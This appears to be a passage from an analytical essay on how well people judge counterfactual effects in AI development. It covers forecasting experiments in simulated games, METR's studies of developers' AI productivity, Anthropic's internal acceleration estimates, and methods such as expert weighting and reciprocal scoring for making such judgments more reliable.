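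Brudevold-Newman and colleagues also offer hindsight bias as the explanation for McKenzie's results, but it doesn't fit his winners well. Hindsight bias should make successful people think they would have succeeded anyway. The Nigerian winners made the opposite mistake and thought that without the prize they would have done worse than the losers were doing. Perhaps $50,000 seems too large to have been unnecessary, while people come to see skills gained from training as their own. People in the two countries erred in different directions when judging how they would have done otherwise, so no standard correction would have fixed both errors.

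A founder who says "we would have built it somewhere else anyway" is answering the same kind of question that the Nairobi women got wrong. OpenAI's researchers in 2022 had also spent years acquiring skills at the company, and may have trouble imagining themselves without them.

### Running history twice

Computer simulations can test judgments about what would have happened if a government or company had acted differently. The organisers run a simulated world to the end, go back to a saved point, change one decision and run it again. They can then ask people what the change did and compare the answers with the second run. Experiments with prizes and training can't test these judgments, because nobody assigns government or company decisions at random.

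IARPA used this approach in FOCUS, its programme on counterfactual forecasting. Hundreds of people predicted how events in complex simulations would have gone if one of the actors had made a different choice on a given day. IARPA reports that the programme helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but its summary includes no scores.

Widmer, Summerville and colleagues have published some details in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. They put people into teams of three and had them analyse one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and a model of city traffic. Each participant worked for 12 hours over six days, and each team answered 18 questions, so each participant spent an average of about 40 minutes per question. Participants first studied the background and what had happened in the original run. They then drew up a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast,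 which they revised after discussing their disagreements.

Widmer and colleagues tested different ways of combining the three members' answers. Counting each person's earlier forecasts as well as the final one worked best in that competition. Giving more weight either to people who had been accurate about the factual outcome or to people whose teammates had confidence in them made the combined answer slightly worse than treating everyone equally. These differences were small, at most 0.0066 points on the scoring scale, and Widmer and colleagues don't give a margin of error. They also don't report the teams' overall accuracy, so the results don't show whether the teams were good at counterfactual judgments.

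The result about factual accuracy is still worth following up, because readers naturally trust someone's counterfactual estimates more if that person's ordinary forecasts have come true. If larger studies confirmed the result, a good forecasting record would be weaker evidence of skill at counterfactuals than it seems.

### A republic and 500 gold

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) also uses a saved game, in this case to test AI models. The game is Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight one another. A forecaster reads a report on the first 60 turns and predicts what will happen between turn 90 and turn 270. In one game, a civilisation called Komi has 19 cities at turn 60, and the forecaster estimates the probability that it will have more than 25 at turn 240.

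Most of the test consists of ordinary forecasts. Lee and colleagues score yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Lee and colleagues closely examined nine models, which scored between 0.220 and 0.313, so the worst would have done better by answering 50% every time. On the most distant questions, even their average of 0.264 was worse than 0.25. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so their errors came from forecasting. All nine date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

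For the counterfactual part, Lee and colleagues copy the game at turn 60 and either switch a civilisation's government to a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury. They then run the changed game and test whether the model's forecasts are closer to what happens in it when the model is told about the change.

These changes resemble the ones people argue about in AI. Komi had 261 gold at turn 60, so another 500 would nearly triple its treasury, much as a large investment might transform a start-up. Some civilisations were already close to becoming republics, so switching one at turn 60 would bring forward a change that was likely soon anyway. Researchers could measure a pass-through by making a civilisation a republic ten turns early and counting how many turns sooner it reaches some later technology.

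Knowing about the change helped all nine models on average. Their scores improved by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. If these are Brier points, an improvement of 0.05 is about what a model gains by raising its probability from 60% to 67% for an event that then happens:

(1 − 0.60)² − (1 − 0.67)² = 0.160 − 0.109 ≈ 0.05

So the models captured something about the effects of the changes, but not necessarily much, because some effects are easy to predict. For example, adding gold to a treasury makes it larger, at least for a while.

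Claude Opus 4.5, a model outside the nine, did much worse when Lee and colleagues told it about the switch to a republic. Its score rose from 0.169 to 0.360, far worse than answering 50% every time. A condition that changed nothing left its score about the same, at 0.165. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was reacting to the republic and not just to the word "if", but they don't explain how this fits with the improvements in the other models. If they scored the answers against the original game, a model that correctly predicted the republic's effects could well look worse. If they scored them against the changed game, the information badly misled the model.

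Predicting the changed game is also different from judging the effect of the change. Suppose an event has a 30% chance in the original game and a 40% chance in the changed one. A model that predicts 60% and 70% is 30 points too high in both games but gets the 10-point effect exactly right. A model that predicts 35% for both is only 5 points off in each game but implies that the change had no effect. The second model has the better expected Brier score, but someone asking how much a decision mattered should prefer the first.

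To score effects directly, researchers would need to run each version many times, because luck also makes two games differ. Suppose a civilisation's treasury varies between reruns with a standard deviation of 300 gold even when nobody changes anything. The difference between the averages of *n* changed and *n* unchanged games then has a standard deviation of

300 × √(2 / *n*)

This is 424 gold with one game of each kind, which could easily hide the effect of a 500-gold gift, but only 42 gold with 100 games of each. Lee and colleagues suggest rerunning the same starting position many times in future versions.

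Lee and colleagues also gave the test to ten people, who answered 24 questions about cities, technologies and gold by spreading probability over ranges of possible values. Individual participants averaged 0.171 and their combined answers scored 0.154, where lower is better. Spreading the probability evenly over every range, which requires no knowledge of the game, scored 0.152.

The pilot gave ten members of the public difficult questions about an unfamiliar game, so it is weak evidence about experts. Lee and colleagues treat it only as a check that people can take the test. As they describe it, the pilot also had no questions about the republic or the gold, so it didn't measure how well people judge counterfactuals.

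### How much carries over to AI?

The Nairobi women had several advantages when they judged women like themselves that nobody has when judging ChatGPT:

| | Young women's businesses in Nairobi | ChatGPT and transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to compare | Many women with and without the programme | One history |
| Outcome | Whether a woman runs a business, which neighbours can see | A date that nobody knows yet |
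| Time between decision and outcome | One to two years | Possibly decades |
| Size of the effect | About half the usual rate of self-employment | Possibly under 1% of the waiting time |
| Reactions of other people | Probably minor | Much of the effect |

Only one condition that might favour accuracy has been tested on the same people and the same outcome. The women did much better when judging others than when judging themselves. The advantages in the table plausibly also helped, but the studies differ in too many ways to show how much each one contributed.

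Small errors can hide small effects. The women in Nairobi who received cash underestimated its effect by 2.3 points, which is tolerable when the effect is 12.9 points. If transformative AI arrives in June 2035, a four-week speedup is about 0.6% of the time from ChatGPT's release to then. A judge would have to be far more precise than the women were to detect an effect that small.

Other people's reactions also make it hard to apply these results to AI. ChatGPT affected AI largely through the reactions of Google, Microsoft and investors. When one woman in Nairobi opens a salon, it probably has little effect on whether another woman across the city does the same. The game Freeciv does have rivals, but they follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

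People can also practise on a simulation and find out after each question how wrong they were. The Nigerian business owners had no such practice, and it's hard to see how anyone could get it for AI history. Practice on games would help only if the skill transfers to real events. There is a little evidence of transfer for AI models, but none for people. Models that forecast Freeciv games well also tended to forecast real events well, though with many exceptions (the rank correlation across 30 models was 0.43). Those were ordinary forecasts, not questions about changed games. Researchers could test whether counterfactual skill transfers by giving the same people questions about simulations and about experiments with known answers, such as the Nigerian one.

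The Freeciv results also give a reason to distrust narrow ranges. For each treasury question, the model gave an amount that the treasury was supposed to have only a 10% chance of falling below. In the longest-range forecasts, the treasury fell below that amount about half the time, because the estimates didn't allow enough for wars and other disasters, which had more time to happen. Someone who says that ChatGPT sped up AGI by one to four weeks is also making a prediction that spans many years, and a war or a new law could change ChatGPT's effects during that time.

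Some parts of an acceleration estimate are closer than others to the settings where people judged well. Companies launch products often, and outsiders can see within weeks whether a rival has brought forward its own launch. An engineer who has watched twenty launches therefore has some basis for judging how a typical company responds to one, as the Nairobi women had for judging their neighbours. Estimates of a release shift deserve more trust than estimates of pass-through, for which nobody has seen a completed case. The same engineer may be a worse judge of how their own company would have fared without its most successful product. Developers also judge themselves when they estimate how much AI tools speed up their work, but researchers can measure that speedup.

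## Can AI insiders tell how much AI speeds up their own work?

Programmers who use AI tools often estimate how much longer their work would have taken without them, and staff at AI companies make similar estimates about their research. These are also counterfactual judgments, but they concern hours instead of years, and researchers can check them by taking the tools away for randomly chosen tasks and timing the work. The average times with and without the tools show whether people are right about AI's overall effect.

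### A coin flip for every task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they finished 246 tasks that took about two hours each. When they could use AI, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with versions of Claude that were among the best models of the time.

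The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, some of them from leading AI companies, to predict the result. These experts read a detailed description of the experiment and earned more money for a more accurate answer. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine learning experts said 38%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the answers work out like this:

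| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Experts' predictions | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

The measured figure is uncertain because the study had only 16 programmers. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% longer to 39% longer. Even if the true figure was 2% longer, the programmers' belief afterwards was off by 22 percentage points and in the wrong direction.

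They could predict fairly well which tasks would be long and which would be short. The correlation between how long they expected a task to take and how long it took was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They were still wrong about how AI affected their speed, so being able to forecast task times didn't guarantee that they could judge how long the same work would have taken without AI.

The programmers' mistake is also hard to explain by self-interest, since they had no obvious reason to overstate how much the tools helped. McKenzie's prize winners in Nigeria similarly overestimated the effect of their prizes.

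Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort. Work that feels easier may also feel faster, but the experiment didn't test this.

The slowdown occurred with models that are now long out of date, among programmers who knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less to contribute. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that other programmers might gain a lot from AI and that better models might soon help even the programmers in the study.

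### When people won't give up the tools

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026:

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than these results show, and calls its data an unreliable signal of the true effect.

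The main problem was that programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

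A few missing tasks like that can hide almost the whole effect. Suppose a programmer has five tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a sixth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All six take 12 hours with AI and 30 without, so AI cuts the time by 60%. If the programmer leaves out the sixth, the experiment will show no time savings from AI.

Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken. Another programmer finished none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI.

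The programmers' beliefs about AI therefore determined which tasks METR could measure. They may have been right to avoid certain tasks, but we can't check, because the experiment has no times for work that nobody submitted. We also can't correct newer claims by subtracting the 39-point error from 2025, which would turn a claimed 60% time saving into 21%, because nobody has shown that the error stayed the same while the tools improved. METR's first experiment is still the only one it knows of that compares the same people's estimates with measurements of the same thing.

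### Faster or more valuable?

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers, students and company founders. Their median estimate was that AI made them work three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median estimates were only 1.4 to 2 times.

Both answers can be true of the same person. METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week making a website with AI, which would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. Without AI, the same week's output would have taken

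36 + (4 × 30) = 156 hours

which makes the academic 3.9 times as fast. But without AI the academic would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If the website isn't worth much, the week was hardly more valuable than it would have been otherwise.

METR considers value closer to what matters for AI progress, though it is harder to judge. Answers to the three questions about value should have been more similar than they were. One question was how long the same valuable work would have taken without AI, and another was what fraction of the value would have been left. Someone who says the work would have taken twice as long should say that half the value would have been left, but the median answers didn't match in this way.

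METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 experiment, and METR leans weakly toward this explanation. But they may have overreacted to that experiment, or AI may help less with their work. If knowing about the experiment made them more accurate, they did better than Babcock's students, who gained nothing from learning about self-serving bias.

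METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was suspicious of two more, and thought a fifth was producing an impressive amount of work but had probably confused quantity with value. It had too little information about the other two. These are extreme cases, so they don't show that someone who claims a twofold gain is also exaggerating.

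The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been especially interested in AI.

Looking back to March 2025, the surveyed workers gave a median estimate that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first experiment was midway through at that time, and its programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, or made them 1.25 times as fast. The two estimates are close, but METR could check only the programmers' estimate, and it was wrong. The surveyed workers did different work, so they may have been right about theirs. Still, another year of experience doesn't seem to have made people doubt that AI was helping them in early 2025.

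### From faster tasks to faster progress

AI research as a whole speeds up less than the tasks that AI helps with. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers. If AI makes half the work in a 40-hour project three times faster, those 20 hours shrink to 6 hours and 40 minutes. The other half still takes 20 hours, so the project takes 26 hours and 40 minutes, which is 1.5 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 20 hours and be only twice as fast.

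People can easily get this wrong by measuring "half" after AI has changed how they spend their time. Someone who now spends 20 hours a week on tasks that AI makes three times faster, and 20 on other tasks, would need 60 + 20 = 80 hours to do the same work without AI, which is a speedup of two instead of 1.5. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's staff surveys count this way. They then overestimate their gain if, like the academic with the website, they now do things they wouldn't have bothered with before.

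Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck because Claude writes so much code. Computing power could be another bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. A programmer who sets up a two-week experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait two weeks for the result.

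AI may come to speed up the parts of the work that are now slow. Anthropic tested whether its models could choose a better next step in a research session than the human researcher had. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. If models take over more of these choices, *p* rises, and the overall speed-up can rise quickly. If AI makes the tasks it helps with ten times faster, the work as a whole becomes 1.8 times faster when AI helps with half of it, and 5.3 times faster when AI helps with 90%.

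### Anthropic counts its own gains

In a June 2026 essay that included its own figures, Anthropic argued that public tests of AI systems can't show how much those systems speed up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Most of that evidence is staff judging themselves or the company classifying its own work.

In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff answered a poll about Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time. The median respondent estimated that it raised their output about fourfold. Earlier surveys, for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had fewer than 20 respondents each. A larger sample doesn't correct an error that respondents share, such as mistaking easier work for more productive work. Respondents may also be biased in the model's favor because they built it and most of them presumably own shares in the company.

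In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. It rates tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). At level 3 Claude "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). This doesn't mean that Claude sets the direction of the research. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

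The index is less subjective than asking people how much faster they feel. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled it from records of actual work, including internal Slack messages. But Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise without the records.

The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude did 26% of the old work instantly and changed nothing else, Anthropic would be 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if supervising Claude took up much of the time saved, and larger if Claude also sped up the tasks on which it only collaborates. The 26% may also include work that nobody would have done without Claude, like the academic's website. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August, and some of their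 work must be work the company would never have paid people to do.

Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also reported in early September on its efforts to automate research. A company that judges such efforts by the tasks its agents complete also has to count the tasks they fail.

Counting only the successes can exaggerate the time saved. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person six hours, a person spends an hour supervising each attempt, and six attempts succeed. If we count only the successes, six hours of supervision replace 36 hours of work, a sixfold gain. But the person also spends four hours supervising the failures and then 24 hours doing those tasks from scratch. All ten tasks therefore take 34 hours instead of 60, a gain of less than twofold.

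### "Drastically faster"

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The claim supported his argument that the industry should slow down to gain "an extra year or two", and it may also have helped to sell shares in his company. In November he added that "everything is happening faster".

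Amodei gave no number in either essay. Anthropic's own system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, found no sustained twofold acceleration. That finding and his claim of a drastic speedup could both be true. A company working at 1.7 times its old pace has sped up drastically by most people's standards without doubling, and a burst of progress that began in the summer would not yet be "sustained" by September. Amodei was also writing about AI in general, while a company can only measure its own progress. But the two statements are compatible partly because "drastically" is vague enough to fit almost any increase.

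METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. It based this on a study between 12 August and 29 October, with access to staff interviews and test results for unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times allows for more kinds of error.

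This supports Amodei on the direction of the change, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic's pace has doubled, because the interval includes values above and below two. It doesn't confirm his date either, because a year's average of 1.9 could come from a steady 1.9 times the old pace or from six months at 1.3 times followed by six months at 2.5 times.

METR got this figure by comparing test results over time, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. But the comparison could mislead if the earlier period wasn't typical, and METR warned that progress then may have been unusually slow. If models gained 10 points a year then and gain 19 now, progress is 1.9 times as fast, but if 13 points a year is more normal, it is only about 1.5 times as fast. The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much models have improved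 at other tasks.

Saying how much of the acceleration AI caused requires a counterfactual judgment again. METR concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the increase of 0.9, so with AI's help alone Anthropic would be moving at about 1.7 times its old pace. This is far below what the staff reported:

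| Measure at Anthropic | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of research staff, March 2026 | About 4 times (median) | A person's output |
| Informal Slack polls, October 2026 | Up to 12 times | A person's speed |
| Automation index, August 2026 | 26% | Share of the work that Claude "leads" |
| METR's estimate, October 2026 | 1.9 times, about 1.7 of it through AI | Pace at which the models improve |

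Amdahl's law could explain the difference. If AI makes 55% of the research process four times faster and doesn't affect the rest, the whole process becomes 1.7 times faster. If AI makes the affected part 12 times faster, that part only needs to be 45% of the process to give the same result. But staff could also produce the same table by overestimating, if AI makes everything 1.7 times faster and they believe it makes them four times faster. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to measure the tasks directly, as METR did in 2025.

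Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more cautious than Amodei or the poll respondents. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it's "hard to say exactly how much". He also defended the company's decision to withhold much of METR's evidence, arguing that it might show competitors how to go faster.

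Knowing exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work would not be enough to tell how much it speeds up the whole field. Suppose transformative AI is eight years away at the old pace. It would arrive in four if every leading company permanently doubled its speed, but the date might move much less if only one company sped up and then got stuck on something AI can't help with.

### Can the acceleration keep itself going?

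People often use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI helping to build better AI. Amodei says this is starting to happen. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term because people use it for many different things. They ask instead whether the process has become self-sustaining, meaning that AI alone could keep speeding up progress even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

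AI can speed up research without meeting this condition, because new ideas also get harder to find. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × effect of capabilities on research × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with an index from Epoch AI. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents launched.

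The feedback is about 60% as strong as it would have to be to sustain itself. Very roughly, each gain leads to a second gain 60% as large, then a third 36% as large as the first, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original gain. This is a lot of acceleration, but it fades because each gain is smaller than the last. So Amodei can be right that AI is speeding up its own development even if Cunningham and colleagues are right that the process can't yet sustain itself. They add that the feedback has recently been getting stronger and might pass the threshold soon.

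The 9% depends on what engineers at AI companies report about their own productivity, so errors in their reports would make it wrong too. A gain of 9% per point makes research 2.4 times as productive over ten points on the index. If engineers report that gain but research is really only 1.6 times as productive, the true figure is just under 5% per point, about a third of what the process would need.

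The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast AI algorithms are improving, including 3.5 times and 10 times a year for the whole process of building an AI system. On the logarithmic scale the model uses for growth, the second rate is about 1.8 times the first. If the slower rate implied a threshold of 15%, the faster one would imply about 8%, all else being equal, and the engineers' 9% would exceed it.

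## Which methods make these judgments more reliable?

The programmers in METR's study misjudged how much AI sped up their work, even though METR could time that work. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without ChatGPT, so people who estimate ChatGPT's effect have to rely on good procedure instead of measurement. Several methods help prevent particular mistakes, and researchers have tested two of them, expert weighting and reciprocal scoring, on questions with known answers.

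### Fix the question

Before anyone gives a number, the judges should agree on the decision, the alternative, the outcome and the date whose knowledge they are judging from. Tetlock and Belkin proposed six criteria for a sound counterfactual in 1996, and Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, goes through them one by one. For ChatGPT they come to something like this:

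| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | One specified change and one specified outcome | OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 31 May 2023 instead of 30 November 2022. How much later does transformative AI arrive? |
| Logical consistency | Assumptions that fit one another and the change | Whatever stops OpenAI doesn't also stop the rival that takes its place |
| Historical consistency | As few changes to known facts as possible | Executives decide to wait at the meeting they really held |
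| Theoretical consistency | Agreement with well-established theory | Investors still want profits |
| Statistical consistency | Agreement with well-established statistical patterns | Rivals answer a successful product about as fast as they usually do |
| Projectability | Assumptions that people can test on other cases | If one popular launch makes rivals hurry, other popular launches should too |

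Logical consistency is easy to violate without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century without railroads. To support this, he assumed that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that implies cars would have arrived 50 years early should also imply that railroads would have been invented.

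Someone judging ChatGPT could make the same mistake by imagining that a safety scare in October 2022 stops OpenAI from releasing it and that Google launches a chatbot that winter. The scare would probably have made Google more cautious too. Virmajoki's example is a breakfast without oatmeal. If the oatmeal is missing because nobody went shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children ate it, the bread is still there. Virmajoki recommends changing only the thing in question. For ChatGPT, that could mean supposing that a few executives changed their minds for reasons that affected no other company.

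Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, adds that the best counterfactuals make fairly short-term predictions and allow for rivals whose behaviour might return history to its original course. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, GPT-4 could have returned history to that course in March 2023. An estimate of a release shift of a few months can meet Levy's standard, but an estimate of an arrival shift usually can't, because the outcome may be decades away.

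Two people can satisfy all six criteria and still disagree, because they may believe different theories about what investors respond to. Tetlock and Belkin were themselves disturbed that each school of thought could support its views with its own favourite counterfactuals. But we can at least use the criteria to see when people are answering different questions.

### Write the estimate down before the decision

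An estimate written before a decision can't be a product of hindsight. It should give a range, the reasons for it, and the writer's interests, such as shares in the company or opinions they have already published. It should also cover what would happen both with and without the decision. In October 2022, for example, an OpenAI manager could have estimated a 60% chance that Google would announce a chatbot within six months if OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a 15% chance if it didn't. Google announced one in February 2023, but readers could score only the 60% estimate because OpenAI did release ChatGPT.

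Such short-term predictions are useful because people can score them before transformative AI arrives. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend attaching a cluster of them to each long-term question. For example, in 2015 experts chose three early signs of a future in which AI disrupts office jobs by about 2040. A good sign is closely related to the long-term outcome but only weakly related to the other signs, so each adds information. Early signs of an arrival shift might be investors raising their AI budgets in the months after a launch, or rivals starting to train their next models ahead of schedule.

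A dated record prevents people from revising their story later, but it doesn't make them impartial when they write it. A company could also write several memos and publish the one that looks best in hindsight, so it should give an outsider a sealed copy of every estimate before it decides. Its lawyers may object, because courts can make companies hand over such documents. It's too late to do this for ChatGPT, so the method mainly helps with future decisions.

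### Split the estimate into parts

If one person estimates that a decision sped up AI by two weeks and another says three months, they have little way to resolve the disagreement. If each of them states a release shift and a pass-through, they may find that they agree about one and can concentrate on the other. They can also ask different people about each part. Engineers at a rival company know whether their company brought a launch forward, and investors know what made them invest.

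There is little direct evidence that splitting a question into factors makes counterfactual estimates more accurate. When Widmer and colleagues gave more weight to team members who had followed their splitting procedure most closely, the combined answers improved by 0.0052 points on the scoring scale. This tiny improvement may not come from the procedure, because people who follow instructions carefully may be better forecasters anyway. Widmer and colleagues didn't compare the procedure with simply asking for an answer.

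Splitting also gives a biased judge more places to be biased. Suppose a rival launched six months early, that half of this was due to the company in question, and that the pass-through is 30%. The arrival shift is

6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.9 months, or about 27 days

A founder who would like a smaller number might choose four months, 35% and 20%, which gives

4 × 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.28 months, or about 9 days

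Each of the founder's figures is only about a third lower and easy to defend, but the answer has fallen by more than two thirds. One precaution is to have a different person estimate each part without seeing the other figures, so that nobody can steer the result.

Honest errors multiply too. If each of three parts is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of

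2^√3 ≈ 3.3

A single guess at the whole isn't necessarily better, since the same uncertainties are hidden inside it. The judge should still make that guess first and then compare it with the product. If they differ by a factor of ten, the judge has made a mistake, perhaps by leaving out an effect such as regulation, or by adding so many detailed scenarios that unpacking has inflated the total.

### Give more weight to experts who know how much they know

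Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method for finding out which experts to trust on a question nobody can answer yet. The organiser mixes the real questions with calibration questions from the same field, whose answers only the organiser knows. Experts give a range for every question, and the organiser weights each expert's answers to the real questions by how well that expert did on the calibration questions.

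Experts get one score for statistical accuracy and another for information. If an expert gives ten ranges that are each supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, about nine should contain it. If only five do, the ranges were almost certainly too narrow, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert who always answers "between zero and a hundred years" will be right every time without telling us anything useful. An expert needs to do well on both to get much weight.

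Between 2006 and March 2015, researchers used the classical model of structured expert judgment in 33 professional studies. Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason not to rely on one impressive expert's range. Their separate analysis of the same studies, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of them.

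That result is "in-sample", meaning that the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge them, which favours the method. A fairer test is to set the weights on some of the calibration questions and check them on the rest. The weights can rarely be tested on the real questions, because the answers usually stay unknown. According to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, technical panels also lack the thousands of experts and years of data that researchers have for forecasts of current events.

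How the organiser combines the answers also matters. In a preprint, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) used the plain average of the experts' best guesses as their baseline. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, which doesn't require scoring the experts, and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 29%. Weighting the distributions by the experts' performance instead improved predictions by 58% over the same baseline.

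For example, if three experts think a decision brought AGI forward by one, two and 60 weeks respectively, and all give narrow ranges, the average of their best guesses is 21 weeks, which none of them believes. The median of their combined distributions is two weeks. The expert who said 60 may be right, and the combined distribution gives that a one-third chance, which the median alone doesn't show.

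Cooke's method would be hard to apply to AI companies. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe it as fairly demanding even in ordinary use. The organiser would need calibration questions that test how well experts judge what would have happened otherwise, and questions about product launches or benchmark scores may not do that. Weighting people by their accuracy about what actually happened didn't help Widmer and colleagues' teams. Better questions would cover unpublished experiments with a control group, such as how much less work a team finished in the weeks when a lottery took away its AI tools. An expert who does well on twenty such questions has shown some of the needed skill, though only for small effects that appear quickly.

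### Pay forecasters to predict other forecasters

Forecasters usually work harder when someone will score them, but nobody can score an estimate of ChatGPT's effect against the truth. For questions like this, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring each estimate against other people's. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, argues that if forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, their best way to match them is to aim for accuracy too.

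Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also agree on a figure that none of them worked out carefully. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same figure, the only stable choice is for all three to do it. It is doubtful that careful work leads everyone to the same figure for AI, since Christiano and Habryka both thought hard about ChatGPT and got very different figures.

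Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the third group, a draw decided who won. The scores below measure error relative to the third group, so lower is better:

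| Group | Median error score |
|---|---|
| Prizes by random draw | −0.34 |
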